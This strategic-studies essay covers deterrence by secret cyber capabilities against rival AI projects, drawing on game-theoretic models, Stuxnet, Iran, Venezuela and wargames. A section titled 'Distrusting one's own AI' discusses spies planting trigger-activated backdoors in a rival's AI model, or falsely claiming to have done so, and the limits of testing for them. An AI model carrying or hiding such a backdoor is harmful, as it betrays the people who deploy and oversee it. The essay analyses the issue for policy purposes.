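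It is easy to overestimate what a state loses by leaking, since publicity sacrifices very little if the victim has already found the malware. Leaks are attractive because they are deniable, but this also makes them less binding, since a leader who never officially made a threat can quietly drop it.

### What officials disclosed about Venezuela and Iran

American officials became more open in 2026. On 3 January, American forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said afterwards that the city's lights "were largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects". Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) notes that the public rarely hears about such operations, especially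 when they may have disrupted civilian infrastructure.

Unnamed officials told *The New York Times* that a cyber operation had cut power to most of Caracas for a few minutes, but neither Trump nor Caine explicitly said that hackers had caused the blackout. Goodin (2026), in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, adds that the reported outage lasted three days in some neighbourhoods near the base where the Americans seized Maduro.

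CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes a more ordinary explanation for the outages. Specialists who examined videos and photographs saw heavy damage to at least three electrical substations, including large bullet holes, and thought it alone could explain the outages. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, said her team saw no widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. Hackers could still have caused a short interruption before aircraft hit the substations, but nobody outside the two governments can say how much they contributed.

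Even a confirmed cyberattack on Venezuela's grid would have shown little about what the United States could do to well-defended targets. The grid had been failing for years, and Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, told CyberScoop that it was "an easy cyber target". *Layered Ambiguity*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Cyber Command itself stayed silent. Cyber Command may have wanted to protect its access to Venezuelan networks, which would also help it watch the government that remained after the raid.

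The Trump administration (2026) later used the operation as a warning. In its national cyber strategy, published in March, it boasts of leaving adversaries "blind and uncomprehending" during Maduro's capture and says that "adversaries are on notice". So the publicity was at least partly a signal, even if the operation had a different purpose. Venezuela's new leaders did become more cooperative, but American soldiers had just abducted their president, which is a more plausible reason than the blackout.

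The disclosures about Iran were more direct. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader. Two days later Caine said that space and cyber operations had disrupted communications and sensor networks, leaving Iran unable "to see, coordinate or respond effectively". Matishak, in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, calls his statement the most public acknowledgement yet of Cyber Command's role in a major operation. Caine gave no technical details (Breaking Defense, 2026). Former officials expected the military to save some capabilities for later in the campaign.

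In remarks published by the Space Command magazine Apogee (2026), he also said that secrecy had been essential for surprise. The United States had therefore used this capability to help win a fight and talked about it only after the fighting began. Any deterrent value would have to come from what Iran or other governments expected next.

Iran's hackers continued to attack. *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (Williams, 2026) describes intrusions at an American bank and an airport, and an Iranian-linked group's claim to have disrupted the network of Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. These attacks aren't a fair test of deterrence, because a government already under heavy bombing has little reason to hold back its hackers for fear of a cyberattack.

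Recorded Future News had reported an earlier operation that Caine didn't discuss, in which Cyber Command disrupted Iranian missile defences during the American bombing of nuclear sites in June 2025. If that report and Caine's account are both right, American hackers succeeded again eight months later, even though the first attack had given Iran good reason to look for them. That second success may be the most informative part of the Iranian case, because it would be better evidence of lasting skill than any public claim. Still, the two operations may have hit different systems, and the Iranians may have struggled to tell the effects of hacking from those of jamming and bombs.

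Williams sees the disclosures about Venezuela and Iran as part of an emerging American policy of publicising offensive cyber operations. This policy could build a reputation that the United States can use against rivals it has never attacked, but it could also weaken other American threats. Libicki warns that a rival that constantly hears about American cyberattacks may conclude that the United States would use them instead of something more painful, such as an air raid.

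### Choosing the rule before the crisis

All of these signals are hard to interpret partly because a government chooses when to send them. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) shows how a state could make even a signal that is easy to send informative by giving up some control over when to send it.

If a government unwilling to fight would gain 10 by looking tough, a military exercise normally has to cost at least 10 to be convincing. Sawada and colleagues instead have the state adopt a binding rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule might require an exercise if the government turns out to be willing to fight and forbid one otherwise, so an unwilling government can't copy the signal. The exercise is therefore as convincing at a cost of 1 as at 10, and the government is still free to back down if the rival challenges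 it.

The rule can even reverse the usual meaning of a costly signal, so that doing nothing indicates strength. If the state will probably be resolved, it is less burdensome to require a signal only in the unlikely case that it isn't.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that governments could bind themselves with laws or automated systems. The closest existing examples are military alert systems such as the American DEFCON levels, which link visible preparations to the level of threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara noted that the Soviets would notice immediately if the Americans lowered their alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts.

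Leaders who can create large audience costs still do better by tying their hands than by using the rule, but there is little evidence that audience costs are usually that large. When they are too small to prevent bluffing, the rule works better in the model and also makes war less likely.

This model concerns resolve, and the state's private information is how much it values what is in dispute. The idea would be hard to extend to secret capabilities. A law could require a government to make an announcement whenever independent inspectors found that it could disable a certain kind of target. But the rival couldn't see the inspectors' evidence, and a government that failed the inspection would be tempted to change the result. The rule would help only if the rival trusted the inspectors more than it trusted the government.

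### Skill, will and one particular project

A government that has watched American operations since Stuxnet can reasonably conclude that American hackers are very good. Libicki thinks that Stuxnet and the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had already made the American arsenal look impressive by 2018. Since then, the United States has become more willing to admit using it. A general reputation like this requires nothing extra to maintain in the short run, and a rival can't learn from it which flaw to patch.

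It also leaves the rival unsure whether its own AI project is vulnerable. Libicki argues that leaders inclined to take risks will use this uncertainty to reassure themselves. They can decide that a cyberattack won't work, or won't do much harm, more easily than they can dismiss an air raid. If two threats would do the same damage on average, he expects the more predictable one to deter better.

In the earlier example, the rival cancelled its project only if it saw at least a 40 percent chance of successful sabotage. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has first-rate hackers, and that such hackers would have a 35 percent chance of stopping the project. It then sees a risk of about 18 percent. Impressive operations elsewhere might raise its estimate of the chance that the state has first-rate hackers to 95 percent, but the risk to the project would rise only to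 33 percent, and the rival would still go ahead.

The state's actions elsewhere cannot raise that figure above 35 percent unless they also reveal something to the rival about how well the project would withstand an attack. The state could send the rival a document copied from the project's servers. The rival would then take the danger more seriously, but would also start looking for whoever copied it.

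## Can suspicion alone deter?

A state may not need to prove that it can sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival already suspects it can. In the earlier disclosure example, a rival that put the chance of a hidden capability at 60 percent never started its project, and proof would only have reassured it. A state in that position should keep quiet and leave the rival uncertain.

### Deterrence by doubt

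Governments have long used doubt about their nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Israel, for example, neither confirms nor denies that it has them, which may frighten its enemies without inviting sanctions. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) makes a formal case that such a policy can work.

Their model has a big power, which must decide whether to attack, and a small power, which can pay to develop advanced weapons. The attempt may fail, and the big power sees neither the attempt nor the result. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. Weapons inspectors could determine cheaply and without error whether the small power is armed, but it can refuse to let them in.

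An unarmed country refuses inspections because they would invite the opportunist to attack. Baliga and Sjöström argue that an armed country also refuses, even though showing its weapons should keep the opportunist away, because the small power might be "crazy", meaning likely to do something like share its weapons with terrorists. A crazy government values weapons more and would be keener to show them off, so revealing weapons makes a country look crazy and an attack more likely. Armed and unarmed countries therefore both stay silent, and the big power can't tell them apart.

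If the weapons would hurt the opportunist much more than an attack would benefit it, even a slight suspicion that a country is armed can deter it. Suppose that attacking an unarmed country is worth 20 to the opportunist, and that weapons would reduce its payoff by 100. Ignoring the crazy type, the opportunist holds back if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the country is armed.

Doubt can also make weapons less common. If everyone could see who was armed, the small power in the model would always try to arm. Under ambiguity, if weapons are expensive enough, it sometimes saves the money and relies on doubt to deter an attack. Even the big power can then be better off without inspections. But the small power must still arm some of the time, because an opportunist that knew it never armed would attack. Under ambiguity, some opportunists also mistakenly attack a country that turns out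 to be armed, and hawks attack regardless.

### What changes when the target can respond

This model assumes that the weapons work just as well against an opportunist that suspects them. But a government that suspects sabotage can search for intruders or disconnect its machines, so its suspicion also reduces the danger from sabotage.

Deterrence also requires stronger suspicion of a sabotage capability than of a nuclear weapon, because a suspected nuclear weapon threatens a loss far greater than the gain from attacking, while suspected sabotage threatens mainly the project itself. In the disclosure example, the rival stayed away only if it saw more than a 50 percent chance that the capability existed. Suspicion should therefore deter more effectively when the hidden capability threatens punishment, such as blacking out cities, than when it threatens denial.

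The argument works better for sabotage in one respect. Baliga and Sjöström need the crazy type to explain why an armed country would hide its weapons, but the owner of an exploit that could stop working if revealed already has a reason to hide it.

Suspicion failed to protect Iraq, Baliga and Sjöström's main historical example, and gave its enemies a reason to attack. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. Iraq had secretly destroyed the weapons in the summer of 1991, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, and the United States led an invasion in 2003 believing Iraq still had them. The doubt may not have been deliberate. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in an article also called *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraqi leaders were stuck because further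 admissions and continued denials both made sanctions relief unlikely, and that they also had trouble controlling their own subordinates.

### Failures that look like incompetence

*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite result for sabotage that the target never notices. In their model, a saboteur benefits if the target doesn't suspect sabotage at all.

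One state threatens another with sanctions unless it abandons a project. The target doesn't know the project's true chance of success, *b*, and has to judge it from how the work is going. Secret sabotage makes the work look worse than it is, lowering the apparent chance of success to *b*/(1 + *γ*). If *γ* is 1, for example, a project with a 50 percent chance of success appears to have a 25 percent chance. To isolate this effect, Vićić and colleagues assume that the sabotage does no physical damage.

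The target knows that some states can carry out sabotage easily enough for it to be worthwhile and that others can't, but it doesn't know which kind it faces. In the equilibrium that Vićić and colleagues focus on, both kinds threaten sanctions, but only the capable kind uses sabotage. Disappointing results could therefore mean that the target's engineers are struggling or that someone is sabotaging their work.

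Let *m* be the probability the target assigns to facing a capable state. The target corrects an apparent chance of success *θ* upwards to *θ*(1 + *mγ*). If success is worth *V* and sanctions would cost *S*, the target gives up when *V* times the corrected chance is less than *S*. A sabotaged project therefore ends if its true chance of success is below (*S*/*V*) × (1 + *γ*)/(1 + *mγ*). The table shows this threshold for the invented values *V* = 100, *S* = 30 and *γ* = 1. If sabotage were impossible, the target would give up on projects with less than a 30 percent chance of success.

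| Target's belief that the state can sabotage (*m*) | Gives up a sabotaged project if its true chance is below | Gives up an untouched project if its true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |
| 100% | 30% | 15% |

An unsuspecting target abandons even a project with a 55 percent chance of success, because sabotage makes the chance look like 27.5 percent and the target blames its engineers. As the target grows more suspicious, it makes more allowance for sabotage. Once it is certain that the state is capable of sabotage, it doubles every disappointing estimate, and the sabotage no longer discourages it.

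The last column shows who suffers from a false reputation. If a state can't carry out sabotage but its rival thinks it might, the rival blames sabotage for its own failures and persists with projects it should drop. Vićić and colleagues therefore advise states to be very careful about implying that they have capabilities they lack. Baliga and Sjöström's unarmed country, however, gains when its rival wrongly thinks it might be armed.

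A state capable of sabotage can also get trapped into continuing it. If the rival is certain of sabotage, stopping would make matters worse, because the rival would keep doubling its estimates even though they were now accurate, and would give up only below 15 percent. So the state keeps paying for sabotage that only restores the situation it would have faced if nobody had invented the technique.

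Vićić and colleagues probably overstate how well hidden sabotage works on a mildly suspicious target. Their target keeps its initial suspicion unless its results are too good for sabotage to be possible. But poor results are evidence of sabotage. If all true chances of success are equally likely beforehand, an apparent chance below 50 percent is twice as likely if the other state can sabotage as if it cannot. A suspicion of 20 percent should then rise to 33 percent, which lowers the figure in the table from 50 to 45 percent. The effect still shrinks to nothing as suspicion grows, but it shrinks faster than they report.

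Hidden sabotage can't communicate a demand, so the mechanism also needs the sanctions, or some other penalty that the target can avoid by stopping, to do so.

### Why hidden failure and known threat conflict

A rival may give up on a project because it expects someone to sabotage it later. If it doesn't suspect sabotage, it may still give up because it thinks its own people can't succeed. Telling the rival about the saboteur strengthens the first reason and removes the second.

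Real sabotage usually does physical damage too, so a target that discovers it learns that its engineers may be better than it thought, but also that an enemy can damage the project. Which matters more depends on whether the target thinks it can keep the saboteur out. Suppose that a project is worth continuing only above a 30 percent chance of success, and that after a series of failures the target thinks incompetence and sabotage are equally likely causes. Incompetent engineers would succeed 20 percent of the time. Good ones would succeed 60 percent of the time without sabotage, but only 15 percent with it. If the target can't stop the sabotage, its overall chance of success is about 18 percent and it quits. If it can, the chance is 40 percent and it continues. The worst capability to reveal is therefore one that the target can block once it knows about it, because the target regains confidence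 in its engineers and can also stop the sabotage.

People involved in Stuxnet seem to have understood this. Normal wear might have broken up to 10 percent of the centrifuges at Natanz. Vićić and colleagues cite an estimate that the failure rate during the attack was perhaps above 20 percent, which was high but not absurd. In an interview published by Michigan Public (2012), the journalist David Sanger quoted an official who said the purpose was "to make them feel stupid".

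Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) describes an early version of Stuxnet that raised the gas pressure inside Iran's centrifuges. Its makers could have let the pressure build until it destroyed hundreds of machines at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. They instead designed the code to stop before that point, so that the centrifuges wore out early. Langner points out that if nobody had ever discovered this version, it would have been "unusable as a deterrent display of cyber power". The version that spread in 2009 and 2010 was much easier to find, and in Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* Langner suggests that the attackers had become less concerned about discovery. This is one specialist's inference about intentions from the code, but it agrees with what the officials said.

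### Did doubt bring Iran to the table?

Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet helped make Iran willing to negotiate. Before 2007 Iran showed little interest in limiting its nuclear programme. By late 2010 its secret contacts with the Obama administration were developing into a regular channel, and in 2015 it signed a deal that restricted its enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

Vićić and colleagues admit that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, and the timing doesn't fit their explanation well. Iran made its main concessions between 2013 and 2015, when it had known about Stuxnet for years and no longer had reason to blame its engineers. They reply that the talks had their own momentum by then. But oil sanctions had become much harsher in 2012, and Iran elected a new president in 2013, either of which could help explain the concessions. The number of working centrifuges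 had also recovered by early 2011, which doesn't suggest that the government had lost faith in its scientists.

The evidence that suspicion removes the effect is somewhat better. After Stuxnet, Iranian officials readily blamed sabotage for accidents. They accused Israel at once when a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, and the Israeli defence minister, Benny Gantz, replied that Israel was not necessarily behind every event in Iran. After a blackout there in 2021, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif promised more advanced centrifuges and said the attack would strengthen Iran's position in the nuclear talks. Zarif had reason to sound defiant, but Iran did increase its enrichment and the talks stalled.

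North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging missile tests. Iran had fired engineers over the failures at Natanz, but Kim built apartment towers for missile scientists and gave one of them a piggyback ride. His treatment of the scientists fits the model, since he could blame a saboteur instead of them. A simpler explanation is that he was pleased because the missiles had started to work, and it remains uncertain whether any tests were sabotaged. Suspicion of sabotage did not stop either country's programme.

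### Distrusting one's own AI

Suspicion could do more damage if it were about the finished AI system. Spies or hackers might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China could insert backdoors while American companies train their models, "or claim that they have done so". The United States might then be unable to trust its own AI for sensitive uses, including the military uses it would need to dominate its rivals.

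The CIA tried something similar against the Soviet Union. In 1981 France gave the Americans documents from KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov that showed what Western technology Soviet spies were looking for. Gus Weiss, then a White House official, proposed letting the spies obtain doctored versions that would look genuine but fail later. Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004) adds that computer chips were designed to pass inspection on arrival and break down only sporadically in use.

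Weiss expected the scheme to succeed even if the Soviets found out, because they would then "question and reject everything" their spies had collected, including the genuine goods. Secret capabilities usually lose their value once the target learns of them, but distrust is an exception. Even if the Soviets had learned that some chips were bad, they would still have had to work out which ones. But Weiss also writes that they never detected the operation, so nobody saw whether they would have reacted this way. Weiss also had an obvious interest in describing the idea as a success.

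A government that heard a claim like the one Delaney imagines could test it in several ways, none of them conclusive. Its engineers could try the model on a huge number of inputs, but like the Soviet inspectors they might see only good behaviour, because almost anything could be the trigger. They could compare the training data and code with protected copies, which would reveal any tampering since the copies were made but not a flaw already in them. They could also retrain the model from material they trusted, which would be the most convincing remedy but might cost as much as the original training run. Or the government could challenge the claimant to demonstrate the backdoor. A successful demonstration would help the engineers remove that backdoor and trace how it got in, but it would also show that the claimant had gained access, and the engineers might still wonder whether there were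 other backdoors.

A false claim of sabotage would be most believable when the target already knew that somebody had the opportunity. If a company had just found intruders in its training systems, even a government that had nothing to do with the intrusion could claim to have planted a backdoor there. Unexplained behaviour by the model would also make the claim more believable. If the company had good records of every change to its data and code, the bluff would probably fail.

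The target might not need to believe the claim strongly. Suppose a government would benefit from using an AI system to help command its forces, but a backdoor would do 100 times as much harm. It should keep the system out of that role if it thinks the chance of a backdoor is above 1 percent. A bare claim from a rival does little to change its estimate, for the reasons Fearon gave. But a careful government might already put the chance above 1 percent, in which case the rival gains from the distrust without saying anything.

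That calculation changes if the government expects to lose a war without the system. If using it is worth 1,000, the government will accept almost a 50 percent chance of a backdoor. Distrust is therefore likely to restrain a state that feels safe but not a desperate one. Distrust also affects how a government uses an AI system more than whether it builds one. In the disclosure example, the project cost 60 and was worth 100. If the government expected in advance that distrust would rule out half of the system's uses, the project would be worth only 50, less than it cost, and the government wouldn't start it. But a government that hears of the backdoor after training has already spent the money, and can still use the model for work where a hidden fault would do less harm.

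### Caution or a harder target

Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity in deterring AI projects, as does Delaney, but they mostly mean ambiguity about when a state would act. In Delaney's example, Russia can't be sure what a stray jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never responded. Russia does know that NATO has missiles, whereas a rival that suspects a secret sabotage capability doesn't know whether there is anything to fear, and it can take precautions in case there is.

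Suppose the rival in the disclosure example takes those precautions, spending 15 on general security such as vetting staff and isolating its networks. This cuts the saboteur's chance of success from 80 to 20 percent, and the rival can do it without any information about the particular flaw.

The rival will buy security once it sees more than a 25 percent chance that the capability exists, which is half the suspicion needed to stop an unprotected project. With security in place, no amount of suspicion will stop the project, because even a rival that is certain of the capability expects to gain 5. The state has then lost most of its chance of sabotaging the project without deterring it. If security cost 30 instead, the rival would never buy it, and any suspicion above 50 percent would end the project.

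So a great deal depends on the resources, including time, that protection requires. Delaney argues that even if the United States could defend its AI projects, the effort might give China a chance to catch up. If a state mainly worries about falling behind, having its rival spend a year rebuilding networks may be nearly as good as having it stop, but a state that fears the finished system gains only a delay.

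## Does secrecy push states to strike instead of threaten?

A missile that a rival knows about can help deter that rival without being used, but a secret exploit deters nobody while its owner saves it, and the target might fix the flaw at any time. The exploit's owner therefore has less reason to wait. If a rival's AI project looks dangerous, the owner may prefer to sabotage it without warning, because the rival would either ignore a threat or respond to it by searching its systems.

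But waiting can still make sense, since the owner might need the exploit more next year. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically, extending Axelrod's earlier work on when to spring a surprise. A spy agency with a double agent has a similar problem, because the longer it waits for an important moment to mislead the enemy, the more likely the enemy is to unmask the agent.

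### When to use a capability that may not last

In the model, a state has a way to attack one target. Each year it learns the stakes, *s*, meaning how much it would gain by attacking that year. (In earlier examples *s* was the chance of sabotage.) The state knows how likely different stakes are, but not when high ones will come. Its decision depends on four other quantities:

- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the capability will still work next year if the state uses it now.
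- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state doesn't use it now.
- The discount rate, *w*, is the value today of a gain of 1 next year.
- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest stakes at which the state attacks.

The state chooses *T* to make the capability as valuable as possible. Let *G*(*T*) be the average stakes in the years when the state attacks. In those years it gains *G*(*T*) and keeps the capability with probability *S*. In other years it gains nothing and keeps the capability with probability *P*. The capability's value, *V*, is therefore

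*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

which rearranges to

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9, and *S* is 0.3. This value of *S* is realistic. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that attacks using zero-days last 312 days on average, and if the risk of discovery is constant, about 31 percent would last a year.

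A state with a threshold of 4 attacks half the time and gains 5 on average when it does. If *P* is 0.95, the capability is worth 0.5 × 5 / (0.145 + 0.5 × 0.585), or 5.71. The table shows the value at every threshold for this durable capability and for a fragile one with a *P* of 0.4.

| Lowest roll at which the state attacks | Value if *P* = 0.95 | Value if *P* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.79 | **4.79** |
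| 2 | 5.27 | 4.66 |
| 3 | 5.61 | 4.29 |
| 4 | **5.71** | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5.39 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 4.12 | 1.53 |

The owner of the durable capability should wait for a roll of 4 or higher, while the owner of the fragile one should attack on any roll. The first row has the same value twice because persistence makes no difference to a state that attacks every year.

Attacking now reduces the chance of having the capability next year from *P* to *S*, so the state loses *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. For the durable capability, this loss is 0.9 × 0.65 × 5.71, or 3.34, so attacking is worthwhile on a roll of 4 but not on a roll of 3. For the fragile one, the loss is 0.43, which is less than the lowest possible roll. With these numbers, a state should attack whatever the stakes if *P* is below about 0.53.

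An exploit with the average shelf life in the RAND data has a *P* of about 0.87, and its owner should wait until the stakes reach 3. But if the attack also needs a foothold that lasts a year on average, as in the earlier illustration, *P* falls to about 0.32 and the owner should attack whatever the stakes.

Stealth has the opposite effect from persistence, because an owner has less reason to save a capability that will probably survive being used. Owners have more reason to wait if very high stakes are possible but rare, which Axelrod and Iliev think is typical of international politics. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the durable capability should wait for a 16, and even the owner of the fragile one should ignore a 1.

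The model doesn't include deterrence, which Axelrod and Iliev leave for future research, but a reward for holding a capability that a rival can see is easy to add. If the owner could display the fragile capability without shortening its life, and the rival's resulting caution were worth 2 to the owner in every year without an attack, the owner should wait for a roll of 3. A secret capability earns no such reward, so secrecy favours attacking sooner even if the capability lasts as long as a visible one.

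### Stuxnet, Saudi Aramco and rare earths

Axelrod and Iliev think the model explains why the United States and Israel used Stuxnet when they did. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, so it probably wouldn't have stayed usable for long if they had waited. Its makers had also hidden it well enough to expect it to keep working for some time after they first used it. And delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth much more before Iran could build a bomb than afterwards.

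Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was much less stealthy. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within days. Mistakes in the code suggested that the attackers had rushed. Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it wasn't passive, which would have made the stakes high enough to justify losing the capability.

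Axelrod and Iliev take their example of a state acting too soon from trade, not hacking. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports, abruptly halted shipments of these materials, which electronics makers need. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in producing rare earths elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China had wasted a long-lasting source of pressure on a minor dispute.

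Later events have weakened this conclusion. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, and still controlled enough of the supply to cause shortages. Like the American officials who hid their ability to track Soviet submarines, Axelrod and Iliev seem to have overestimated how quickly the other side could fix its weakness.

The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth, persistence and stakes after they knew what each state had done. They also predict that as more people search for flaws, states will use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes, because someone is more likely to rediscover any given flaw. They had the growing market for zero-days in mind, but AI systems that find flaws should have the same effect.

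### How a hidden advantage can make both sides confident

A secret capability can make a crisis more dangerous even if its owner is in no hurry to use it. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a state that has secretly hacked the systems a nuclear-armed rival uses to detect attacks and order launches. The hacker knows the rival's weapons may not work, so it sees no need to back down. The rival doesn't know this, so it thinks it can stand firm too. The hacker can't correct the rival's mistake without losing its advantage.

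Fearon's example of two states dividing 100 dollars illustrates the danger. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 20. Each expects to gain 30 by fighting, so both would prefer an even split. Now suppose one state secretly raises its chance of winning to 95 percent. It now expects 75 from a war, while its unsuspecting rival still expects 30. Those expectations add up to 105, so no division of the 100 dollars can satisfy both. If the rival knew about the change, it would expect to lose 15 in a war and would accept almost any offer.

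Many writers worry more about a target that discovers an intrusion and launches its weapons before it loses them than about one that never notices. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but they think an undetected intrusion is more dangerous, because a target that discovers the intrusion may realize it is weaker than it thought and decide to compromise. Their predictions depend both on whether there is an intrusion and on what the target believes, since it may also react to a false alarm.

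| What the target believes | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| There is an intrusion it can't undo | It may give in to a bluff, or strike first | It may give in, or strike first |
| It has found and removed an intrusion | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger when a strong state faces a much weaker one, as when the United States faces North Korea, because the stronger state is likely to get into the weaker one's systems and unlikely to be noticed.

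Gartzke and Lindsay call the overall risk tiny but worth attention because a nuclear war would be so terrible. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay also emphasises how hard it would be to gain covert control of a nuclear command system.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that secret cyberattacks could leave a state unaware that a rival had already compromised its systems, and that two states might go to war because each thought it had a good chance of winning. AI makes this worse because nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missiles by satellite.

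A state with a hidden way to sabotage a rival's AI project would have less reason to accept a negotiated limit on AI, and the rival, believing its project was safe, would have little reason to offer one. But as long as the state trusted its hidden capability to work, it might also feel less pressure to attack openly by bombing the rival's data centres. American officials had hoped, for example, that Stuxnet would make an Israeli airstrike on Iran unnecessary.

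### Wargames with hacked nuclear forces

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to examine how people behave when nuclear command systems may be vulnerable. Schneider's archive record, *International Crisis Stability War Game*, lists 580 players in 115 teams, drawn from government, the military, industry and universities. Each team acted as a national security cabinet. According to an early description by CISAC, a Stanford research centre, in *Wargaming War Games*, the researchers randomly assigned players to one of four versions of the game. In the control version, neither side's command system had weaknesses. In the others, players learned of a vulnerability in their own system, a way to exploit the enemy's, or both.

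The researchers compared three possibilities. Uncertainty about whether its weapons would work might push a team to strike first, or it might make the team more careful. The third possibility was that teams that trusted their exploits would attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

In the first scenario, 38 of the 115 teams put their nuclear forces on alert, 19 used a cyber exploit and none used a nuclear weapon. In the second, 79 of 97 teams went on alert and 9 used nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. The researchers were more worried about the overconfidence of teams with exploits, which encouraged aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

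This supports half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, since players with a hidden advantage became bolder. The game can't test the other half, because no team played the enemy and nobody worked out the results of each team's moves. It is also a weak guide to sabotage, because a cabinet that won't launch a nuclear weapon just because it fears losing the weapon might still quietly wreck a computer system because it fears losing the ability to do so.

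The target's layout may also matter. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that networks with highly centralised information or command hubs can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. The most advanced AI projects also concentrate a great deal of computing power in a few data centres. If one successful attack could stop a whole project, a state with short-lived access would be more tempted to try it.

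### Would states attack to win an AI race?

A preventive attack is one that a state makes because it expects its position to get worse if it waits. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to such attacks. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. After considering three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

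The newsletter Import AI summarises four factors that affect the risk of an attack: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what its downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. That risk is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to come fast and the first state to keep its lead.

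The finding about monopolies fits poorly with MAIM, which mainly expects states that are behind to sabotage the leader. A leader that already had AGI could see its value and might be able to use it to hack its rivals. It would also have little reason to threaten them first if it could quietly stop their projects.

Sabotage may also be likely even when war is not. Covert sabotage is cheaper than an open attack and less likely to start a war, so it does better on the third of the four factors. The second factor is more doubtful. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might take the risk if a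 rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, just as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

Specialists disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end and Burdette and Demelash's work at the low end. The paper also suggests that the United States could reduce the danger by deciding not to threaten its adversaries' existence, even if it had AI that would let it overpower them. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a rival that believed this promise would see lower stakes and have less reason to use its sabotage capability. But such a promise, like a claim to have a secret exploit, is hard to make believable.

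*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls on the American government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or physical force could prevent China from reaching AGI first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the same race. It finds that states might cooperate to stop AGI from spreading once the model includes wider dangers, such as people misusing AI or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

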